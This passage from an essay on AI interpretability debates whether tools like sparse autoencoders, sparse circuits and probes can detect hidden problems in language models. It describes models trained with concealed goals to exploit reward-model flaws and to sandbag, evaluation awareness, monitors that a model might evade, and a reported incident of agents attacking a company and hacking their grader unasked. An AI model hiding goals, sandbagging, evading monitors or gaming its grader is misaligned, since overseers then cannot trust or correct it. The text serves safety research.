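Here $a$ is the real activations, $\hat{a}$ is the activations simulated from the explanation, and $L$ is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. If $\Delta$ is zero, the explanation has captured everything about the feature that mattered for prediction on that text. This test is harder to pass than one that only checks whether the simulated activations correlate with the real ones, because small errors might greatly affect the rest of the network.

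The other measure, circuit faithfulness, tests whether a circuit is sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. Researchers test sufficiency by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking that the model behaves the same way. They test necessity by disabling only the circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears. They usually disable a component by mean ablation, which fixes its activation at an average value.

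The result depends on which average researchers use. If they average over examples of the task itself, the supposedly disabled components can still supply information that all those examples share, such as the fact that the text contains an unfinished string. Averaging over the model's whole training data removes most of this shared information. Causal scrubbing, an even stricter test, replaces an activation with one from another input that is equivalent according to the explanation. If a component carries only the type of a quotation mark, its activation from any other text with the same type of mark should work just as well.

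Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He wants them to move to stricter measures as their methods improve. He also sees an incentive problem, because a result that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than an older one. To fix this, he wants the field to value rigour more.

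These measures are well defined, but they don't fully answer the DeepMind team's objection. As with a smaller SAE reconstruction error, nobody can tell from a partial faithfulness score what the result is good for. A perfect score would clearly be valuable, but researchers will be working with imperfect ones for a long time.

### What the sparse circuits show

Most of Gao's optimism rests on work he did at OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

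They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similar small units) that could still do it:

$$\min_m \; L_{\text{task}}(m) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_0$$

The mask $m$ switches each node on or off, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task, $\lVert m \rVert_0$ counts the nodes left on, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The researchers switched nodes off by mean ablation over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

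One circuit closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type. Another neuron's value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The model then writes the matching mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

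Gao compares these results with a well-known circuit from 2022 for indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom passed the bill to", a language model should continue with "Anna". The researchers traced this behaviour to more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. They didn't try to explain the model's MLP layers, which contain its neurons. The new circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour that Gao considers roughly as complex. They also passed a somewhat stricter test, because the 2022 work averaged only over examples of the task.

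The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, as Gao partly acknowledges. The 2022 researchers studied an existing model, whereas his team built new models to be easy to interpret. He guesses that researchers can extend the technique to existing models.

A second circuit gives better evidence of understanding, because it led to a prediction. The task is to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far:

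$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

In this simplified version, $b_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $d$ is the average of the $b_i$, which the model uses as a proxy for how deeply the list is nested. A later attention head makes the model output two closing brackets if $d$ is high enough. Because $d$ is an average, it shrinks as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would omit the second closing bracket in a long nested list, and it did. They could also make it add an extra closing bracket by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. This attack also worked on dense models of similar ability.

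A correct prediction of this kind meets one of Casper's standards for engineers and is a small piece of evidence for universality. It doesn't yet meet Marks's standard of beating other methods in a fair comparison, because a programmer who knew nothing about the circuit might have found the same failure by trying some long lists.

### From small models to large ones

Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The circuit that tracks a variable's type was only partly interpretable. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. This matters for safety because no one can write examples of a danger they haven't thought of.

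The larger problem is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. The researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models, and they found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

One of the two ways they suggest around this is to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 (2020), then look in frontier models for the patterns that recur. Gao's own essay suggests a more modest start with an interpretable version of GPT-1 (2018), from which researchers could learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

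The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. Researchers could limit this to a narrow and important topic such as deception. In a first trial with four-layer models, researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A similar change involving colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect. These trials show that a concept can sometimes carry over, though the dense model may not compute its answer by the same steps.

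Later work strengthens the case for the small models. Gao had acknowledged that connections picked at random from a sparse model were much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses this problem by looking for explanations of single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have one, far more than in dense models. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so a list of explained weights wouldn't yet explain the model. The dense comparison model, Pythia-70m, has only about 70 million parameters.

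The most rigorous explanations so far come from models that pose no danger. Researchers can find circuits in large existing models with Anthropic's circuit tracing, which Gao describes as giving up some rigour to work on frontier models. Gao and colleagues point out that the method doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend to the tokens they do.

### Whether anyone could fully understand a model

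A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is attainable. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, the person would need to hold all the detail the model has learned about the world, which is too much for a human mind. Having plenty of time for each question wouldn't help, because to be certain of an answer, the person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could overturn it, and that again requires all the detail.

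She might settle for a good argument instead of certainty. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but in real models some components work against the answer that others support. Components also compensate for one another, which troubled the DeepMind team and adds to the difficulty. The commenter wondered why anyone would still call such a reduced goal ambitious, but wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue because they seem likely to give researchers new abilities and to stay relevant for very different AI systems.

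Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible. He and his colleagues also mention in their paper that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

This objection creates a dilemma for the view that tests should wait. The best reason to insist on nearly complete understanding is to prove that a model will never lie, but the commenter thinks nobody will be able to prove that kind of claim. If researchers settle for partial understanding, they have less reason to postpone tests, since Marks would expect partial understanding to be useful already. Supporters of waiting could resolve the dilemma by identifying a level of understanding that is short of complete, clearly beyond today's tools and useful for safety. Gao's idea of a sparse model for deception alone might be an example, but it is still only a proposal.

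### What an early test can get wrong

Some of the case against early tests holds even if full understanding is out of reach, since a tool may fail because it is immature. Sparse circuits would fail any test on a frontier model today because the method is too expensive to run there, so the failure would not be evidence about whether circuits are a good way to detect deception. Another commenter on Gao's essay thinks a research direction should count as promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. Such research could look very limited now.

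A hopeless tool would fail the same tests as an immature one. Researchers can partly distinguish the two by testing the reason they expect a tool to work. The DeepMind team, for example, predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because its features would be more meaningful. This was mostly false, which counts against the reasoning as well as the particular SAEs. Repeating a test as the tool improves also helps. If SAEs get better at reconstruction for two years and their results on safety tasks don't change, it becomes hard to blame those results on immaturity.

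Critics also complain that today's tasks favour simple methods, because answers are easiest to check when a problem shows up in behaviour. For example, prompting won Nguyen and colleagues' comparison. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that interpretability has drawbacks that the simpler methods don't have. If researchers keep only the tools that win such comparisons, the tools they keep may have little to do with understanding.

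Developers should still use the simple method where it works. The complaint is a better argument for harder tests than for later ones. Researchers can train a model to have a goal it doesn't disclose, or choose a case in which its written reasoning leaves out the real cause of its answer. A tool that does worse than prompting on an easy task might do better on these, but researchers have to run the tests to find out.

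### Discoveries that nobody planned

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was the commenter who asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin planning for impact. He objects to starting research from a plan for impact, as well as to the two-week limit on exploration. He thinks it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, so researchers who start from such a plan will steer away from them. Olah had made a related point in 2023. He thought a field as young as interpretability would gain more from researchers who followed their own tastes, including their sense of beauty, than from research planned backwards from safety goals.

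Ngo later clarified that he wanted more scientific work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeded, would let people know in advance that a system was safe. He contrasted this with engineering that reduces risk only if people get lucky. He counted ambitious interpretability as scientific. He was less sure about pragmatic interpretability, and worried that a project to stop models from behaving differently under evaluation might turn into a way to produce evidence for politicians and company leaders. But he considered pragmatic interpretability much more principled than the other safety work he was criticising.

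Another participant replied that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people call science. Someone else objected that curiosity may have driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that deep learning took off when the field set that goal aside to improve measurable results. He admitted that such an explanation is easy to construct after the fact.

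Potts offers examples from interpretability itself. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a surname followed "Professor" earlier in a text, they help the model write the same surname the next time "Professor" appears. Their discovery led to better state space models, an alternative design for language models. The discovery of register tokens improved image models. These cases support Ngo's claim that basic findings can become useful in unexpected ways. But they mostly made AI more capable, which someone who fears that dangerous models will arrive too soon may not welcome.

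Ngo's argument is a good reason to let some researchers work without proxy tasks, which the DeepMind team also wants. The argument is a much weaker reason to stop others from testing existing tools, since even a failed test can reveal something nobody planned to look for.

### Training models to explain other models

Jacob Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, thinks both camps are missing something. He agrees with the pragmatists that research needs to stay close to real behaviour and data. He also agrees with the ambitious camp that networks build complex computations out of simpler parts, and that a good explanation must use this. But he finds the ambitious programme very indirect and possibly impossible. He proposes training an AI assistant to interpret another model, using a task the assistant can't do well without learning something important about that model's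 internals, such as predicting the model's behaviour from its activations. Researchers would also have to design the assistant so that people can access what it has learned.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built such a system at Transluce, the research organisation where Steinhardt works. Their assistant has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the activations of the model under study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compresses them into a short list of concepts:

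$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

The encoder scores the activations $a$ at each token against 32,768 learned directions, the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, with an adjustment $b$ for each. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ converts the result into input for the decoder. The decoder, an adapted copy of Llama, receives only these concepts and a question about the model, which it has to answer. Since the encoder doesn't receive the question, the concepts it selects have to be useful for many questions.

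The researchers first trained both parts on ordinary web text, which needs no labels. They cut each passage into three pieces of 16 tokens. Llama processed the first two, the encoder compressed Llama's activations on the second, and the decoder predicted the third. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about its user, such as the user's marital status. They reserved gender and age for the test.

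With enough web text, the assistant matched a rival called LatentQA, whose decoder reads the activations directly instead of through a short list. Replacing the encoder with a separately trained SAE gave poor results, which supports the DeepMind team's suspicion that good reconstruction of activations isn't a reliable guide to usefulness. The assistant also revealed that Llama had used secret hints when prompting Llama could not. Interpretability has a chance to beat a simple baseline in harder cases like this.

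Steinhardt calls the approach scalable by design, because researchers can keep adding data and computation. In the first results, though, the concepts became easier to interpret with more training text, but the improvement started to level off after about 100 million tokens, which is very little for a language model. By then, SAEs with 50 active features had already overtaken the assistant's encoder on this measure. Huang and colleagues suspect that their training task may be too easy to force the encoder to keep improving.

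People also have to be able to trust the assistant. Olah had raised this worry about all AI-automated interpretability, because anyone who uses one AI system to audit another needs a reason to believe the first. The short list of concepts partly addresses this, since people can inspect the concepts behind each of the assistant's claims. For example, when Llama refused a harmful request, its stated reason was typically to protect the user, but the assistant's explanation was legal liability. The researchers checked the list and found that concepts related to liability were active.

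This makes the assistant's answer more credible, but a concept can be active without causing the refusal. To test for causation, researchers would have to suppress the liability concepts and see whether Llama still refused. The list can also be hard to interpret. In one example, the assistant had to work out from the names "Jeff" and "Luis" that Llama represented its user as a man.

The restriction to a short list also hurt performance on some complex tasks, so developers may have to choose between a more accurate assistant and one they can check. Steinhardt suggests replacing the list with something more structured, such as logical formulas, and rewarding assistants for claims that people can test. Under this plan, the assistant would have the complete understanding that ambitious researchers want, and people would see only the parts it could explain to them.

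## The case that interpretability will not be ready in time

A plan to understand models first and apply the tools later assumes that there will be time for both. In April 2025 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of interpretability's most prominent supporters, gave estimates that imply AI could become extremely powerful several years before anyone can inspect it reliably. Some other researchers doubt that a few extra years would be enough.

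### Amodei's deadline

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, correct it with further training and scan it again to check whether the training had worked. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035.

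But Amodei also thought that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes this kind of AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to use a computer as a remote worker would. He says it could, for example, prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.

If AI of this kind arrives on the earliest dates, the scan will be three to nine years late. The phrase "as soon as" allows for a later arrival. But in *We are near the end of the exponential*, a 2026 interview, the podcaster Patel asked Amodei what had changed over the previous three years, and he answered that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. If the AI arrived a year or two after the earliest dates, the scan would still be late.

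His optimism about the tools came from recent progress. A year before his 2025 essay, researchers couldn't follow a model's reasoning from one internal step to the next. By the time he wrote it, Anthropic could show how a model found the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce Austin. Anthropic had also used SAEs to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model.

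Amodei says in the same essay that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them. He expected a model to contain millions of circuits, but researchers had found only a few, mostly by hand. His bet therefore depends heavily on automating the search.

He thinks each advance in interpretability improves the odds that powerful AI turns out well, so he doesn't treat the deadline as all-or-nothing. He made three proposals to improve those odds further. The first was more interpretability research, at Anthropic and everywhere else. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on it, and warned them that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to win customers who need explanations. Mortgage lenders, for instance, sometimes can't use an opaque model because the law requires them to explain their decisions.

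He also wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making these tests compulsory because nobody yet knew what such a law should require. Finally, he proposed restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He believed this could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend waiting for interpretability to mature.

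Spending two full years this way would reduce a gap of three to nine years to between one and seven, and faster research would have to close the rest. Amodei was also very doubtful that companies would slow down, even within democracies, because so much money was at stake. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. The plan is somewhat circular, because developers might need good interpretability to gain the time to develop it.

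### What the 2027 goal would require

Amodei also announced that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That is at least three years earlier than his forecast for the MRI, which he described in similar terms. Perhaps the company set itself a target it didn't expect to meet, or perhaps "most" is meant to be a lower standard. A tool that caught 60% of problems would meet it, even if it missed the rare and well-hidden ones that worry safety researchers most.

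It is hard, even in principle, to establish whether Anthropic has reached the goal. To know that a tool detects most of a model's problems, researchers need to know how many problems there are. They know this when they have planted the flaws themselves, but nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems. Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its 2026 findings on Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that its tools can detect evaluation awareness, but that is only one problem, and detecting it doesn't show what share of all problems the tools would catch. With 2027 about to begin, these results fall well short of showing that Anthropic has met its goal or is close to meeting it.

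Potts, who calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas, wrote in August 2025 that it had not really come close to making AI safer. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic towards users. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or examined particular activations to find the cause.

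Sycophancy shows up readily in behaviour, so it gave researchers little chance to show what interpretability could add. Anthropic's steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5, which came out after Potts wrote this, are a better example of the tools revealing something that ordinary tests had missed, though they were far from a general scan.

### Whether models are too complicated to explain

Amodei worries that interpretability will not be ready in time, but Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think that reverse engineering will probably fail however long it has. They wrote their essay partly in reply to Amodei's, and the online magazine AI Frontiers published it a month after his.

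Their first premise is that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components affect one another through weak connections. Scientists rarely understand such systems by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain a decision by adding up the contributions of single neurons.

Their second premise is that an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to shrink the model by a factor of about a billion. If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a far simpler model. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the rare cases that no simple rule gets right. Since those are often the dangerous cases, they conclude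 that an explanation people can understand will leave out much of what matters for safety.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded most strongly to a different kind when they used another set of texts. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for a single task. Those components did worse when the team changed the format slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved. Their AI Frontiers essay also cites a test in which SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would let some of this research continue, but they want the field to fund it less and plan on the assumption that it will not succeed.

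The argument about length is strongest against a complete account of a model. A developer who wants to know why a model refused one request may need only a short explanation. Short explanations can also be informative about rare cases. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found takes a few sentences to describe, and they used it to predict an unusual failure on long nested lists. Their model was very small, though, so the example doesn't show that the approach would work on a large one.

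Potts objects to the comparison with other complex systems because neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They ought to be easier to study than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. Nanda gave Wiblin an example of an experiment this allows. Researchers can ask a model which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Babe Ruth plays. They can then rerun the Ruth question, replacing the activations in one part of the model with those from the Jordan question. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part helped supply the fact. Nobody can run such a clean experiment on a human brain. But good experiments only make an explanation easier to find, and it may still be too long for anyone to use.

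The alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott propose, representation engineering, also involves looking inside the model. Researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits, and use these patterns much as they use probes and steering vectors. Hendrycks helped develop the method and says it has made models more honest and harder to attack. He and Hiscott point out that a real MRI works at this level too, since it shows which areas of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron. So their argument, if it succeeds, defeats the ambitious programme but does not affect much of the pragmatic one.

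### Why a complete list of features might not be enough

One objection, already circulating in 2023, is that even if researchers listed every feature in a model, as Olah hopes, they might not be able to tell from the list whether the model was dangerous. A feature that responds to pictures of guns could belong to a model that would try to hurt people or to one that screens luggage. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking or recognising a test, depend on many features working together, most of which are harmless and useful by themselves. Having today's date makes a model a better assistant, for example, but may also help it work out whether it is being tested.

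Deception is also hard to detect because there may be nothing to find at the time of the scan. A model might cooperate simply because cooperation works well while people are watching, and only plan what to do when they stop once an opportunity arose. Researchers who looked for thoughts about betrayal before then would correctly find none.

A list of features can still be useful. Researchers could follow up a suspicious feature by testing when it becomes active and what happens when they suppress it, as Anthropic did with features related to fake content in Sonnet 4.5. But these experiments test only particular situations and can't cover everything the model might do, which is the limit a complete list was meant to overcome.

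The same critics thought that people would probably do better without interpretability in most of its proposed uses. They expected that if a company announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would most likely have caught the model by prompting it. The shutdown investigation at Google DeepMind and the GPT-4o episode both fit that expectation, although neither involved a model that was trying to hide anything.

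### Nanda's doubts about high reliability

Nanda no longer thinks interpretability offers a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. His earlier view rested on the argument that a deceptive AI can write whatever its developers want to read, but should find it much harder to fake its internal computations. He now thinks this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than the behavioural tests it is supposed to replace, because interpretability tools also have serious flaws.

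He argues first that the tools miss things. SAE reconstructions contain errors, and a model seems to contain a long tail of odd, half-learned rules alongside its cleaner structure. He also argues that researchers usually have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they can't tell how much they have missed. To rule out deception, they would have to show that the unexplained part contains none, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough for that, or 99%, or 99.99%. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

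He concludes that neither current interpretability approaches nor behavioural methods will give high reliability against superintelligence, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, because one well-supported finding would be enough, though failing to find anything is only weak evidence that the model is aligned.

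A case Nanda described to Wiblin shows that even a successful experiment can mislead. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to have changed what the model knew, because the model then gave directions to the tower by way of Rome. But when someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. Nanda thinks the researchers had left the old fact in place and added a new one so strong that it overrode everything else, including facts about Obama.

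He thinks the same mistake is common in work that tries to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Often the knowledge is only suppressed, and anyone with full control of the model can remove the suppression fairly easily. This is a problem for Hendrycks and Hiscott, who list unlearning among the successes of representation engineering.

Nanda's forecast covers only research by people. He says he can't reason well about what would happen if large numbers of highly capable AI systems worked on interpretability, which might happen before superintelligence arrives. They could, for example, inspect every feature of an SAE in detail. Amodei's country of geniuses might finish the scan that its developers had failed to build in time. But somebody would first have to decide whether to trust those systems, the problem Olah raised about using one AI to audit another. Nanda would give the AI systems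 other safety work first.

He also doesn't think everything depends on superintelligence, since earlier systems could be very dangerous and still be much easier to test and control. He told Wiblin that finding deception in those systems with medium reliability would be incredibly helpful.

### Working on other safety methods

People who accept that the tools will be late or unreliable still disagree about what to do. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to put the effort elsewhere, setting safety goals and engineering models to meet them without waiting for a mechanistic account of how the models work. Others prefer methods that need no access to activations. Nanda suggests asking many copies of a model the same question while they can't coordinate, and checking their answers for inconsistencies. Developers could also edit a model's chain of thought so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't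 being tested.

Developers can use these methods now. If Potts had to stake his livelihood on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large, varied teams of people and AI systems trying to expose its weaknesses. He would still invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

There are signs that the other methods may also fail. Models increasingly recognise tests, and reading their chain of thought isn't a dependable replacement for testing. Nanda told Wiblin about an experiment in which researchers asked a model to compare two elements' atomic numbers, then asked again with the elements reversed. The model sometimes contradicted itself, and argued for each answer without mentioning the order of the question. He thinks it matters more whether a model could do something difficult, such as sabotaging code, without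 writing down its intentions. That is a fair point for now, but it gets weaker as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which Lindsey reports of Claude Mythos 5.2. So the other methods will also work only for a limited time, and dropping interpretability would leave developers with little to fall back on when they fail.

### Keeping interpretability as one signal among several

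Nanda himself proposes combining imperfect methods. Probes take little enough compute to run all the time, so a developer could use one as a first check on a deployed model. If the probe flags something, the developer could run a slower check that takes more compute, such as having another model read the chain of thought. Interpretability can also improve behavioural tests, as it did when Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5.

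How much a second check adds depends on whether it catches what the first one misses:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(B)\times P(I \mid B)$$

Here $B$ means that behavioural tests miss a deceptive model and $I$ means that the interpretability tool misses it. Suppose, for illustration, that behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models. If a probe misses 30% of the models that get through, only 3% escape both checks. The probe is a worse detector than the tests in this example, but it still cuts the number of failures by 70%. But if the probe detects only crude deception that the tests would have caught anyway, $P(I \mid B)$ is close to 1 and the number of failures hardly changes.

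A good average score is therefore weak evidence of a probe's value here. Researchers would need to know how it performs on models that behave well under testing, and known examples of those are scarce. Combining methods is still the most sensible way to use tools like today's, since each method needs to provide only some independent information, not near-certainty. This also fits Amodei's view that partial progress is valuable. But a developer with several weak checks may feel safer than the evidence justifies, particularly if a clever model could evade them all in the same way.

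### Slowing capabilities to gain time

If the tools are behind, another response is to delay the models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

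He says two things changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them.

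Slow progress in interpretability isn't one of these two reasons, although the fear of losing the ability to understand AI comes close. But he does expect a slower pace to help companies with interpretability, as well as with alignment, testing and operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In 2025 he had expected any "smoking gun" to come from interpretability. But when he changed his mind about slowing down, he cited what a group of agents had done in plain view. That suggests the plan was less circular than it looked, because developers didn't need good interpretability to argue for more time. It also supports the critics who expected the important warnings to come from behaviour, at least while models are no better at hiding their actions than those agents were.

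Amodei thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks the time would be much more useful now than in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. Studying the alignment of the models of that period, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models are full of useful information. The DeepMind team gave the same reason for testing tools on today's models. But by his 2025 forecast, the full scan was still roughly three to eight years away in late 2026. An extra year or two would probably produce better partial tools but not the full scan.

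Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it, but also on how carefully developers train it and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Instead, he called for laws including compulsory risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

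In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but thinks it doesn't go far enough. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project believe that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' plans to have AI speed up safety research. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so they think the slowdown will probably need an international agreement. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. Lifland is discussing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, which is a more demanding goal than building a scan that finds most problems.

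If interpretability tools are behind mainly because researchers have mapped only a few per cent of the features and circuits, more years and better automation should help. But if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that no explanation short enough to understand can cover the dangerous cases, most of the extra time from any slowdown would be better spent on other safety research.

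## What tests with planted problems have shown

Optimists and pessimists about interpretability are both partly guessing how well the tools would work on a model with a hidden flaw. Tests on model organisms can replace some of this guesswork with evidence. They can also show whether investigators find the planted flaw more often with the tool than without it, which reconstruction error and faithfulness scores don't measure.

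### The 2025 auditing game

Most later work of this kind builds on an auditing game that Sam Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic reported in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, which companies use to train chatbots. People can't rate every answer, so a company trains a reward model to predict their ratings, then trains the chatbot to score well with it. If the reward model has flaws, the chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of being helpful. Marks and his colleagues trained their model on invented documents that described 52 of these flaws, such as higher scores for answers that recommend films or use unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit the flaws and to hide that this was its aim.

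Three of the four investigating teams found the hidden objective, though the search was probably easier than it would be in a real model. The invented documents described the flaws openly and attributed them to a supposed Oxford study. An investigator with access to the training data might find these documents through semantic search, which matches text by meaning, without looking inside the model. Marks later cited the strength of semantic search in the game as a reason to be less impressed by the SAEs' results.

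The game's SAE had another advantage because the researchers had trained it on the same documents. Developers could also train an SAE on a real model's data, but that data probably wouldn't include documents that explained the model's hidden goal so plainly.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) removed this second advantage. They rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a ready-made SAE that had never processed the documents. The replica exploited five flaws they had left out of its later training, which suggests it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

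They first tried to find the replica's goal without examining its internals, by having it write the user's next message or complete a passage about "the assistant" in the third person. In the original game, these methods had revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, but on the replica they revealed almost nothing. However, one SAE feature was active when the model exploited a flaw, whether it was recommending a film, encouraging the user to vote or quoting a country's population. It was also active on the invented documents.

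An investigator might still have missed it, because in the original Llama this feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and somewhat to text about machine learning. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the goal when they interpreted the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

### Playing the game more than once

People can play a given auditing game only once, since they know the answer afterwards. With four teams of varying skill, nobody can estimate how much any single tool helped. AI agents avoid both problems, because researchers can start many copies from the same point and compare those that have a tool with those that don't.

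In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. But they had used this game while developing the agent, so these results may not be representative.

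Investigators did worse in a British game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which concerns models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. They examined ten models, some of which a rival team had trained to sandbag. They tried ten detection methods, including questioning the models, probing their activations and retraining them to bring out hidden abilities, and none reliably identified the sandbaggers. Some techniques looked better in hindsight, but according to the paper, success by people who already know which models are sandbagging is weak evidence that a technique would have won the game. The same caveat applies to the SAE feature in the replica.

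The British researchers could not estimate a detection rate either, because they had only ten models and one team. They say such games can reveal how methods fail but can't guarantee that a method is safe to rely on.

### DeepMind's test of SAE probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a very different kind of test in the same month as the original auditing game. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned, as Marks did, that a tool that will eventually help with problems like deception should already make something new possible, and they wanted to know whether SAEs did.

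They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and compared two kinds of probe:

$$s_{\text{plain}}(x) = w \cdot a(x), \qquad s_{\text{SAE}}(x) = \sum_{j \in S} u_j f_j(x)$$

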